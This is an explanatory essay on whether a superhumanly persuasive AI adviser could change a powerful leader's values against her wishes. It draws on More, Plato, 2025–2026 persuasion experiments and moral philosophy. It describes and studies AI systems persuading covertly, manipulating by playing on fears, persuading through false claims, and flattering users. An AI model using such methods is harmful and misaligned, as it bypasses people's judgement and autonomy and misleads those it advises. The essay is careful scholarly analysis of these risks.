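# Could a superhumanly persuasive AI adviser change the values of a powerful person who does not want them changed?

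## The question and the argument behind it

Powerful people mostly take advice on how to get what they already want. Asking only for this kind of advice is instrumental consultation. Some powerful people now consult AI systems, which may come to change minds more effectively than the best human persuaders could under the same conditions. Could such a system (the adviser) change what a powerful person (the listener) wants, when the listener does not want to change? The answer depends partly on psychology and partly on philosophy. The worry about rulers who will not hear unwelcome advice is much older than computers.

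### More and Plato on advising rulers

Thomas More set out the problem in Book I of *Utopia* (1516) as a conversation in an Antwerp garden. A character named More and his friend Peter Giles urge Raphael Hythloday, a well-travelled philosopher, to enter some king's service, because a prince can do good or harm to a whole nation. Hythloday refuses. He imagines the king of France asking his council how to keep Milan, recover Naples and subdue the Venetians. One councillor proposes a league with Venice that will last only as long as the king needs it, another wants to hire German soldiers, and a third would win over the Emperor with money. Hythloday then imagines himself telling the king to leave Italy alone. Even the character More concedes that the speech would be badly received. Hythloday concludes that men with such a bias would be "deaf" to all he could say.

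Most of the imagined speech is about means, or how to achieve a given aim. Hythloday tells of the Achorians, an invented people who conquered a second kingdom for their prince and found it as much trouble to keep as to win. They got rebellion, taxes, crime at home and a king too distracted to govern either country. A king who wants only glory and revenue could accept all of this, call off the invasion, and still want glory and revenue as much as before. He would have changed only his opinion about means. But Hythloday also wants the king to love his people and govern them gently, and in a second imagined council he argues that a prince should care more for his people's happiness than for his own. A king who came to care this way would have changed a final value, something a person cares about for its own sake. Advisers change rulers' opinions about means all the time, but final values are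 harder to change.

Hythloday expects the king either to throw him out or to laugh at him. Greater eloquence might help an adviser whom the king laughs at, but not one he has already sent away.

The character More agrees that the council would not listen to such a speech, but he thinks the speech is at fault. He says a wise counsellor fits his words to the play already on the stage, works with tact, and tries to make things go less badly where he cannot make them go well. Hythloday thinks that a court would corrupt such a man before he improved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas More*, the real More probably wrote this exchange after the description of the island, when court business was already taking up his days. He went on to serve Henry VIII and was executed in 1535 after refusing to support the king's campaign to end his marriage. His character's advice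 is relevant to AI because an adviser that talks with a ruler every day doesn't need to make a speech.

Hythloday's historical example is Plato, who tried to make a philosopher of Dionysius the Younger, tyrant of Syracuse. According to a letter of disputed authorship in Plato's *Epistles* (Bury's translation, 1929), Dionysius grew fond of Plato and craved his praise but avoided his lessons rather than refuting his arguments, and "with his resistance, won the day". As a young man, Dionysius's courtier Dion had heard the same teaching from Plato and had changed his whole way of life.

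The letter also contains an early description of instrumental consultation. Plato writes that some rulers forbid their counsellor, on pain of death, to meddle with the government, and order him to advise only on how they can most easily satisfy their desires. He compares this counsellor to a doctor whose patient will not give up an unhealthy life, and thinks that both should stop advising. A counsellor who stops avoids serving the ruler's desires, but does not change the ruler's aims.

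### Will the powerful come to want what is good?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human ability), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise the same doubt about such a world. They ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, work out what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictatorship might turn out well, because the dictator would discover what is valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this. In Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that some who hold the view do not even believe in objective moral truths.

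Superintelligent advice is one of the main reasons to hope that people's moral views will converge. Much moral disagreement may come from factual errors, or from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out, and AI could find both. It might also produce ethical arguments that no human has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept all this but still think widespread convergence is unlikely, because people who start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting could end up with very different views without anyone making a mistake.

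Many people may also have no interest in where reflection would lead them. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that countless years of ethical thought would lead them to spend the money quite differently, because no argument could justify putting the partner first. They would probably still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether their values are fundamentally wrong.

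This rests on a distinction philosophers draw between wanting something *de re*, roughly "of the thing itself", and wanting it *de dicto*, "of what is said". A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who asks to speak with the manager. If the manager is his friend, and Bob would lose interest on learning that somebody else has the job, he wants the manager de re. If he has a complaint for whoever is in charge, he wants the manager de dicto, and he may go and find out who that is. People can want what is good in either way. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. She wants the good de re if she would carry on after learning that something else was better, and de dicto if she would switch.

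A person who wants the good de dicto has a reason to ask an adviser whether her aims are mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people today mostly do not behave as if they wanted this, and instead want more of the things they like, including their own power. MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasize the de dicto wish because they believe that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so people would be lucky to reach one without aiming at it. They allow that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, reflection might itself create the wish in people who began without it.

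Explanation might help where bare advice fails. They are less sure about this, but still expect that arguments would often leave people unmoved. An argument that would persuade someone if they had a far greater intellect and millions of years to think may not persuade them in a short time with the mind they actually have. They compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, similarly thinks that people who heard surprising moral answers from an AI might not believe them and probably would not care much.

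The priest example illustrates one difficulty well but is a poor guide to others. The priest has never encountered a computer, so he lacks the concepts that the argument needs. A modern politician who hears that a policy will ruin a hundred thousand farmers understands what that means. An adviser can also use several conversations to look for an argument that starts from something the listener already cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest, in a passage on what else could go wrong, that some ideas may be so potent that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them. They have false factual beliefs in mind, but the suggestion still fits poorly with the priest example, because it implies that a listener's resistance depends a good deal on what the speaker finds to say.

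### The river treaty

Suppose a head of government is preparing for talks with a country downstream over a shared river. She asks her AI adviser only how to win a treaty that lets her country keep most of the water. She gives no weight to the people downstream, and considers their wells and harvests only where they affect the talks.

The adviser might tell her that a harsh treaty would provoke the neighbour into closing its ports to her exports. If she then offers more water, she has changed an opinion about means. A change in her final values would show if the neighbour lost its ports and with them any way to retaliate. If she would then take the water back, her final values have not changed. If she would still leave the farmers enough to live on, when nobody could make her and she had nothing to gain, she has come to care about them for their own sake.

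She could get that far without any wish to do good de dicto. She might start caring about these farmers, as Alice cares about the poor, and remain bored by ethics. So an adviser could succeed with her even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the powerful will not converge on the correct moral view. But changing her values might not bring her closer to the moral truth, if there is one. Her other values might still be badly wrong, and an adviser might use the same skill to make her care less about her own citizens or more about national glory.

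### The case that the adviser would succeed

Against Hythloday's doubt and its modern successor stands an argument with five premises:

1. The adviser can out-persuade any human. Its supporters can point to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where AI systems shifted political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did.
2. It can shift final values as well as opinions about means. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.
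3. Power and a purely practical interest do not protect the listener. The head of government's office, and the fact that she asked only about treaty terms, leave her as open to influence as other people, or nearly so.
4. The listener does not guard effectively, a guard being any measure she takes in advance to keep the adviser from changing her values.
5. The adviser's makers build it to try, and whoever deploys it allows it to try.

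If all five hold, the adviser will probably change what she wants. The first premise supports this conclusion less than it seems to. It compares the adviser with human persuaders, and if the best of them would have almost no effect on her indifference to the farmers, an adviser many times better might still fail. The second premise has to provide the missing reason to expect success. Much of the dispute over it is about how reasons can affect a person who does not already share the value in question, including whether believing that something is wrong gives anyone a motive to avoid it.

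The argument also works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises are not independent, because a more persuasive adviser is more likely to affect her final values, get past her practical frame of mind, and talk her out of her precautions. Persuasive skill does not make the fifth premise more likely, because that premise depends on the people who make and deploy the system.

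Some of MacAskill's later remarks favour the argument. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he said he expected AI systems to advise heads of state, and expected people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI. He thought many would be "happy to be guided" as trust built up over the years. He was speaking mainly of people without strong views, so this does not contradict the essay. But a leader who trusts her adviser on ports and tariffs may be slow to notice when its advice moves on to moral questions, such as what she owes to strangers.

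The same interview is more mixed on the fifth premise. MacAskill describes a range of possible designs, from a fully obedient AI to one that pursues goals entirely its own. He prefers something in between, an AI that helps people reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral theory. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* likewise favours "proactive prosocial drives", which are dispositions to benefit society beyond the user by doing more than refusing harmful requests. An adviser of this sort might ask the head of government whether she has thought about the farmers, but it would not keep pressing her until she cared about them.

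There are reasons to give the AI even less initiative. An AI with no vision of the good has no goal to seize power for, and if it starts to manipulate people, its developers can recognise at once that something has gone wrong. MacAskill calls this a great argument but is unsure whether it works. He also concedes that developers have less say when the customer is a government, as in the river case. A head of government who can dictate the terms of supply may order an AI that acts only as a tool.

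Commercial habit could also make the fifth premise false. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse takes seriously the worry that AI systems will produce something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. An adviser like that would help her to the water and praise her firmness. But an adviser might also try to change her values without anyone intending it, since training can leave a system with goals that its developers did not choose. The premise covers only deliberate design, so the argument may leave out some of the ways an attempt could happen.

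Even if the adviser could change her values, whether it *should* is a separate question. It might show her what the treaty would do to particular villages and let her judge, or it might learn which fears keep her awake and play on them until she gave way. The second method looks like manipulation, which is influence that misuses or bypasses a person's judgement. It also seems to undermine her autonomy, meaning her governing of her life by her own values and judgements. But it might work better. Even the first method may not respect her, since she asked for help with a treaty and wanted her values left alone. The people downstream would still have reason to hope that the adviser tried to change them.

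## What superhuman persuasion means and how close AI has come

The argument that an adviser could change a listener's values starts from the premise that the adviser can out-persuade any human. People who discuss superhuman persuasion may mean at least three different abilities. An AI system might change minds more than ordinary people can, or more than the best human persuaders can, which would make it superhuman. It might also persuade a particular person who is determined to resist. In text conversations between strangers, AI has already out-persuaded both ordinary people and experts. Nobody has shown that it can persuade someone determined to resist, as the head of government in the river case may be.

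### Why beating every human is not enough

Researchers measure persuasion by averages, and an average can be high even if many people did not move. Suppose an AI system moves people by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and the best human moves them by 8. Everyone who talked to the AI may have moved 14 points, or a third of them may have moved 42 points while the rest did not move at all. The AI is more persuasive on average in both cases, but in the second, a head of government who is set on keeping her values could easily be among the two-thirds who did not move.

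Participants in these experiments also have little reason to resist. They signed up to discuss whatever topic comes up, are paid for it, and lose nothing by changing their minds. A determined listener can refuse to discuss a subject, or discount what the adviser says about it. Suspicion alone seems to help people resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) starts from earlier findings that AI persuades people less when they distrust it.

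Much also depends on who the listener is, as Plato's very different results with Dion and Dionysius suggest.

To test persuasion against determined resistance directly, researchers would recruit people who hold a view firmly, tell them what the AI was about to attempt, and pay them if they left with the view unchanged. Some participants would probably hide a change of mind to collect the money, so the researchers would also need a way to detect that. The main studies of AI persuasion have not included a test like this.

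### AI against expert persuaders

In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found insufficient evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, differed overall from humans in persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provided much clearer evidence of a difference in 2026, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, supported the 2026 work.

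In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The attitude shift is the change in agreement compared with this control group, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

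The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had competed at world championships. For the third experiment, the researchers brought in 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could research the issues in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also practiced with real participants for about an hour and a half. The canvassers received the issues a week early and earned £140 an hour.

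AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual human did better than it. It shifted attitudes by 13.9 points on average across the first two experiments, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The canvassers shifted them by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. Among participants who began by opposing the position, AI won over 48 per cent, while the human groups won over between 24 and 34 per cent. Still, AI failed to win over about half of these opponents in a conversation, even though they had no particular reason to resist.

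In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance, and see what AI would have said at key moments. They remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The researchers also tested a restricted AI, which had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Attitude shift compared with unrestricted AI |
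|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When limited to human speed and length, AI did about as well as coached debaters. Whether it is superhuman depends on whether speed counts as part of the skill or as a condition that a fair contest should hold equal. For the head of government, speed is part of the skill, because her adviser will write as fast as it can unless she limits it.

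The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose that charity to give the canvassers the best chance, because their firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. People who talked to the AI were more likely to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts.

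Changing what people say does not reliably change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A head of government might agree after such a conversation that the farmers downstream deserve water, but still sign the treaty as originally planned.

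The researchers point out several limits to their comparison. Their participants had all chosen to take part in online studies, and people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the humans they tested. People may also be less persuasive when typing than when speaking, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so no one could use prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A head of government may have known and trusted her closest human advisers for decades, and AI's lead over strangers may not extend to them. But an AI adviser would also become familiar to her after some years of daily use.

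### The number of claims

AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can supply. In the first three experiments, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade with information, because earlier work had found this the most effective approach. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in attitude shifts. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

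The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent of the variation in the shifts, less than the number of all claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

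Stories and warmth did not appear to give the human persuaders an advantage. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. Participants also rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

It is less clear why more claims should persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A listener who wanted to resist could learn not to be impressed by quantity, but that would not help much if one claim in forty was about something she had always cared about.

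The evidence for this explanation is limited because it covers only thirteen groups, and persuaders who made more claims also differed in other ways. The restricted AI is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to it, but besides making fewer claims, it wrote shorter messages and replied more slowly.

If the explanation is right, it also suggests a limit to how far a single conversation can shift attitudes. The researchers related attitude shifts to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with 4.2 extra points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, AI would need around 1,500 claims to double its 13.9-point effect, and nobody could take in that many in a quarter of an hour. The calculation is rough because it extends the pattern far beyond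 anything tested, and a cleverer adviser might choose better claims instead of making more.

### Training, personal data and the choice of model

Several of the same researchers had earlier run a larger set of experiments on what makes an AI system more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift attitudes by 1.6 points more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

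The team also trained models directly for persuasion. They built a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose internal settings anyone can download and modify, and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. The method made a small open model, which could run on a laptop, about as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024.

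Giving the models information about the listener made surprisingly little difference. They received people's starting opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions details such as age and party, but this added only 0.43 points on average. That is somewhat reassuring, because public worry about AI persuasion has often centred on messages tailored to individuals. But an adviser could learn far more from years of working with one person than from a form with a dozen answers. It might know which arguments had persuaded her before and whom she was trying to impress.

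Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI system combining the most persuasive options would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Disagreement clearly didn't make people immune, though their larger shift doesn't mean they were easier to persuade, because they had further to move. An estimated 30 per cent of the system's claims would be false, compared with 16 per cent for the average system tested. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

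The lost accuracy looks more like a side effect than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material. In the river case, an adviser with detailed records of wells, harvests and villages might not run out for some time, so it could perhaps stay honest and remain almost as persuasive.

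Other researchers have found larger differences between models and a weaker role for facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on the US minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. On college fees, a conversation with AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, and a one-minute campaign video raised it by 13.5. This does not show that AI is superhuman, because a conversation has advantages over a video whether a human or an AI is talking.

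In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, raising the share of people taking its side by 18.7 percentage points. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive, raising it by 11.8. These figures are shares of people, so they are not comparable with shifts on the 0 to 100 scale. The instruction to argue from information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

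Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate how much each conversation relied on ten strategies. Urging people to take a concrete step had the strongest link with changes of mind, arguing with them directly was linked to smaller changes, and citing sources and numbers had no clear link. These results partly conflict with the explanation that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims. The conflict is limited because rating the use of sources and statistics is different from counting factual claims, and because a chatbot may urge action mostly on people who are already changing their minds. Still, the results give reason to doubt that presenting more facts is the best approach for every model and every listener.

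### What happens when the conversations repeat

The effect of a single conversation mostly fades. In September 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* re-surveyed the attitudes of 2,782 participants from its first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their original conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. The two-week follow-up in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was too short to tell whether changes in moral judgement fade in the same way.

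A head of government would talk to her adviser repeatedly, so her total change in view depends on whether the effects of separate talks add up. Suppose they discuss the same question once a month, each talk moves her by 12.9 points, and the effect then shrinks by the same proportion every month. To fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months, the effect must keep about 83 per cent of its size each month, since (1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.826. If the effects add, the second talk brings her total to 23.6 points, made up of 12.9 new points and the 10.7 that remain from the first. After the twelfth talk she will have moved about 67 points, and the total will approach 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74, which could take her from firm opposition to firm support.

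If the effects do not accumulate, each talk only restores what has faded since the last one, so she stays within about 13 points of where she began, however many years the talks continue.

The total of 74 points also depends on how the effect fades over time. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. If it kept shrinking at that pace, the total would approach only 20 to 22 points, but almost nothing would be left after ten months, when some of the effect did remain. A curve that fits both measurements, falling quickly in the first month and slowly afterwards, gives a total of about 62 points. That estimate combines two studies that used different models, and the 1.9-point figure is itself uncertain. Using the ends of its margin of error (0.4 and 3.3) in the simple calculation gives totals of 44 and 101. The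 higher total is impossible on a 100-point scale, so simple addition must stop working at some point.

No experiment has tested whether the effects of several full conversations on the same question accumulate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest. This field experiment gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's views had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for people who had a single openly persuasive conversation.

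This gives some reason to doubt that small doses accumulate. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The users whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the rest, but their views moved no further. But the doses were very small. Four in ten users in the group never encountered the subject, and the passages about it typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. An adviser working on a water treaty, by contrast, would have reason to mention the people downstream nearly every day.

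*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right kind of repetition by having 770 Italians talk to the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. Participants reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. The study had no control group, so its data cannot show how much of any change the conversations caused or whether their effects accumulated from week to week.

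There are reasons to expect something between the two extremes. An adviser that used its best arguments in the first month would have weaker ones left for the sixth. But by then it would have seen which arguments worked on her, and it would keep finding new ones in things like a drought or a photograph of a dry well.

### How the sceptics' arguments have held up

Some people doubted that superhuman persuasion was possible. One of their better arguments was that if persuasive skill could go very far, someone should have shown it by now, yet history has no clear cases of extraordinary human persuaders. Famous politicians mostly rose once, in circumstances that happened to suit them. Hypnotists work on people who want to be hypnotised. Salespeople owe much of their success to finding the right customers and making many attempts.

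The human results of 2026 fit this picture. Within each group of persuaders, the typical spread between individuals was only about 0.7 points. But AI then beat all of them by several points, so their similarity did not mean they had reached the limit of what is possible. They may have been similar because they all type slowly and can recall only so many facts at once.

A related argument is that natural selection may already have made humans about as persuasive as anyone can be, because people have always gained from persuading each other. There was no similar pressure to be as good as possible at mathematics. The 2026 results refute this argument for text conversations between strangers, but not for face-to-face talk among people who know each other, where most of the selection would have happened. Selection should also have made listeners resistant to persuasion, since people who were easily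 talked out of their own interests would have done badly. This resistance would protect a determined listener even from a speaker who out-argued everyone else.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted more specifically in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A critic on the forum LessWrong replies in *ai is not normal technology* that events are already proving them wrong. The critic's evidence is thin. In one debate experiment, GPT-4 usually out-persuaded humans when given personal details about its opponents, but the experiment measured changes of opinion, not actions against self-interest. The critic also cites suicides linked to chatbots. These are alarming, but they involve no comparison with trained humans, and people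 in crisis may be unusually vulnerable.

The donation experiment is better evidence against the forecast, because giving money away has a cost and AI far outdid professional fundraisers. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and a person who gives to a children's charity may be doing something she already values. The fundraisers also worked alone, without the tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The forecast now looks doubtful for trained people working alone, but it is still open for teams and for sacrifices that people would regret.

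Sceptics also say that people resist persuasion they take to be hostile, and no evidence from 2026 contradicts this. Velez and colleagues exposed some chatbot users to quiet persuasion, and those users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They used it as much as other users during the study but were less inclined to keep it afterwards. A head of government who noticed that her AI adviser was biased or trying to persuade her could replace it.

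## Whether arguments can change values as well as opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people think about a policy, but the argument's second premise is that an adviser can also change what a listener cares about for its own sake. A persuader might change a listener's factual beliefs, her judgements of particular cases, her final values, or her conduct. These often change together, but each can change alone.

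### Four changes at the river

Suppose the head of government believes that the farmers downstream get their water from mountain springs. Her adviser shows her a survey proving that their wells depend on the river. She accepts the survey but keeps her plans for the river, because she never cared whether the farmers had water. Her factual belief has changed, but her values have not. The adviser could also change her opinion about how to achieve her goals without changing her values.

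A judgement of a particular case can change without any new fact. She has always known that one town downstream took in refugees from her country during a war, and she has always thought that people should repay such debts, but she has never connected the two. When the adviser connects them for her, she decides that it would be wrong to leave this town dry. Her view of the next town along the river doesn't change, and pressure from her coalition may lead her to sign the treaty anyway.

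She might also come to care about the farmers for their own sake but still think the same treaty is right, because she cares much more about her own voters. Nobody would notice the change until a wet year, when she would send the spare water downstream instead of keeping it behind a dam.

Finally, the adviser might draft the treaty with a generous minimum flow, which she leaves in because removing it would mean another week of talks. The farmers get their water, but her beliefs and values have not changed.

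The farmers have most reason to care about her conduct. But the second premise is about her final values, which are the hardest of the four to observe.

### Hume, Williams and McDowell

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can use reason to work out what is true and what will lead to what, but their aims come only from desires. For example, Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger is not reasoning badly. On this view, the head of government could know everything about the farmers and still not care about them, without making any mistake that an adviser could point out.

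Hume's claim is about reason, and an adviser can use other means. Hume also thought that feelings pass between people much as vibration passes from one string to another. An adviser that described a failed harvest well enough might make a powerful person feel sympathy for the farmers without proving anything.

Bernard Williams developed a more generous version of Hume's view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive they already have, or one they could reach from their existing motives by sound deliberation. Motives that rest on false beliefs do not count. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he does.

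Williams counts many things as motives, including loyalties, personal projects, emotional habits and dispositions to judge things good or bad. When people deliberate, they look for means to their ends, but they also work out how to combine two aims, or which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. Someone who imagines in detail what getting his wish would involve may stop wanting it, or may find that he wants something new. Williams notes that other people's persuasion can encourage this.

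Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a family of soldiers, and his relatives insist that family honour gives him a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. If Owen could not decide to join by deliberating from his own motives, Williams thinks the family's claim is false, confused, or a misleading way of saying that things would be better if he joined. Williams calls the suggestion that Owen is irrational to refuse "bluff".

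An adviser that followed Williams would look for a motive the head of government already has that could lead her to care about the farmers' needs. Perhaps her grandparents farmed, or she prides herself on never attacking an opponent who is already beaten. It would be rash to assume that she has no such motive. Williams discusses people who seem to have no interest in something they need, such as medicine, and remarks that anyone could rarely know that they truly lack the motive.

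If she really had nothing of the kind, the adviser could still call her cruel or selfish, and Williams would not object. But it could not truthfully tell her that she was irrational to ignore the farmers. Telling her so falsely might still change her values. Williams accepts that the family's moving rhetoric could make Owen want to join the army and believe that he has a reason to, but denies that Owen would be deliberating correctly. He also thinks that no sharp line separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion, so it might be hard to say whether an adviser had reasoned with her or converted her.

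John McDowell replied to Williams in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995). Ethical reasons clearly do not move some people, and McDowell observes that on Williams's view these people may not have such reasons. McDowell defends the possibility that they do. According to Moezzi's *Normativity in Internal Reason and External Reason Debate*, McDowell denies that a person must reach a new motive by rational deliberation, and holds that someone could instead come to see the matter rightly through a conversion.

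Such a conversion need not be religious. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* begins with a drawing that one person sees as a rabbit and another as a duck. It then describes two friends in the same situation, one who thinks their friendship calls for help and one who is concerned only with the opportunity. Both might know all the same facts. If McDowell is right, the second friend may be missing something real, and the head of government may be too if she looks at a map of the river and sees only cubic metres of water.

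On this view the adviser could truthfully tell her that she was overlooking a reason, even if that reason did not move her at all. But it might have no argument that would convince her, since she could reject any premise about what matters. It would then have to show her things, or introduce her to people who saw the farmers differently, and hope that her view changed. It could also convert her to a mistaken view this way. Coming to care about national glory might feel just as much like seeing clearly for the first time, so the feeling would be poor evidence that she was right.

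All three philosophers allow that the adviser could change the powerful person's values. They disagree about whether this would correct a mistake she had been making or only change what she wants.

### Believing that something is wrong

Suppose the adviser convinces her that the treaty is wrong. In the Forethought essay on moral convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out a difficulty whether or not moral beliefs motivate people. If moral beliefs do motivate people, they may prefer not to acquire beliefs that would make them act against their own interests, which could explain why many people are reluctant to hear a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate people, they may accept the conclusion and change nothing, just as many people agree that they should give more but don't.

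The adviser could still succeed in either case. The head of government can avoid a belief only if she anticipates it. The adviser can brief her on harvests for the negotiations without stating a moral conclusion, and she may come to think the treaty unfair before she realises what the figures imply. A belief that gave her no motive could also have some effect, for example by making it harder for her to defend the treaty to a journalist.

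An argument might also change her motives, but too little to change what she does. Williams finds it plausible that someone who believes she has a reason to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it, though he allows for weakness of will. If her new belief gave her a weak motive to help the farmers, but her wish to be re-elected always outweighed it, an observer could not tell that the motive was there.

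### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, seems to support the second premise most directly. The researchers analysed data from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. In each of eight rounds, participants read about someone doing something questionable, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job, and rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same event again.

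In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and secretly tried to change the immorality rating. It argued for leniency if the initial rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

| What the chatbot did | Immorality rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
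|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The figures for the stricter view come from only 26 people, because the others had no ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise.

The effect on punishment was inconsistent. Punishment ratings moved slightly towards the chatbot's position just after the conversations, but this overall effect was no longer detectable two weeks later. Arguing for leniency had no clear effect at either point, and arguing for strictness had a clear effect only after two weeks. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because they had instructed the chatbot to target immorality ratings, and because punishment is a separate kind of response. That may be so, but people who had come to care more about favouritism would presumably want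 harsher penalties for it.

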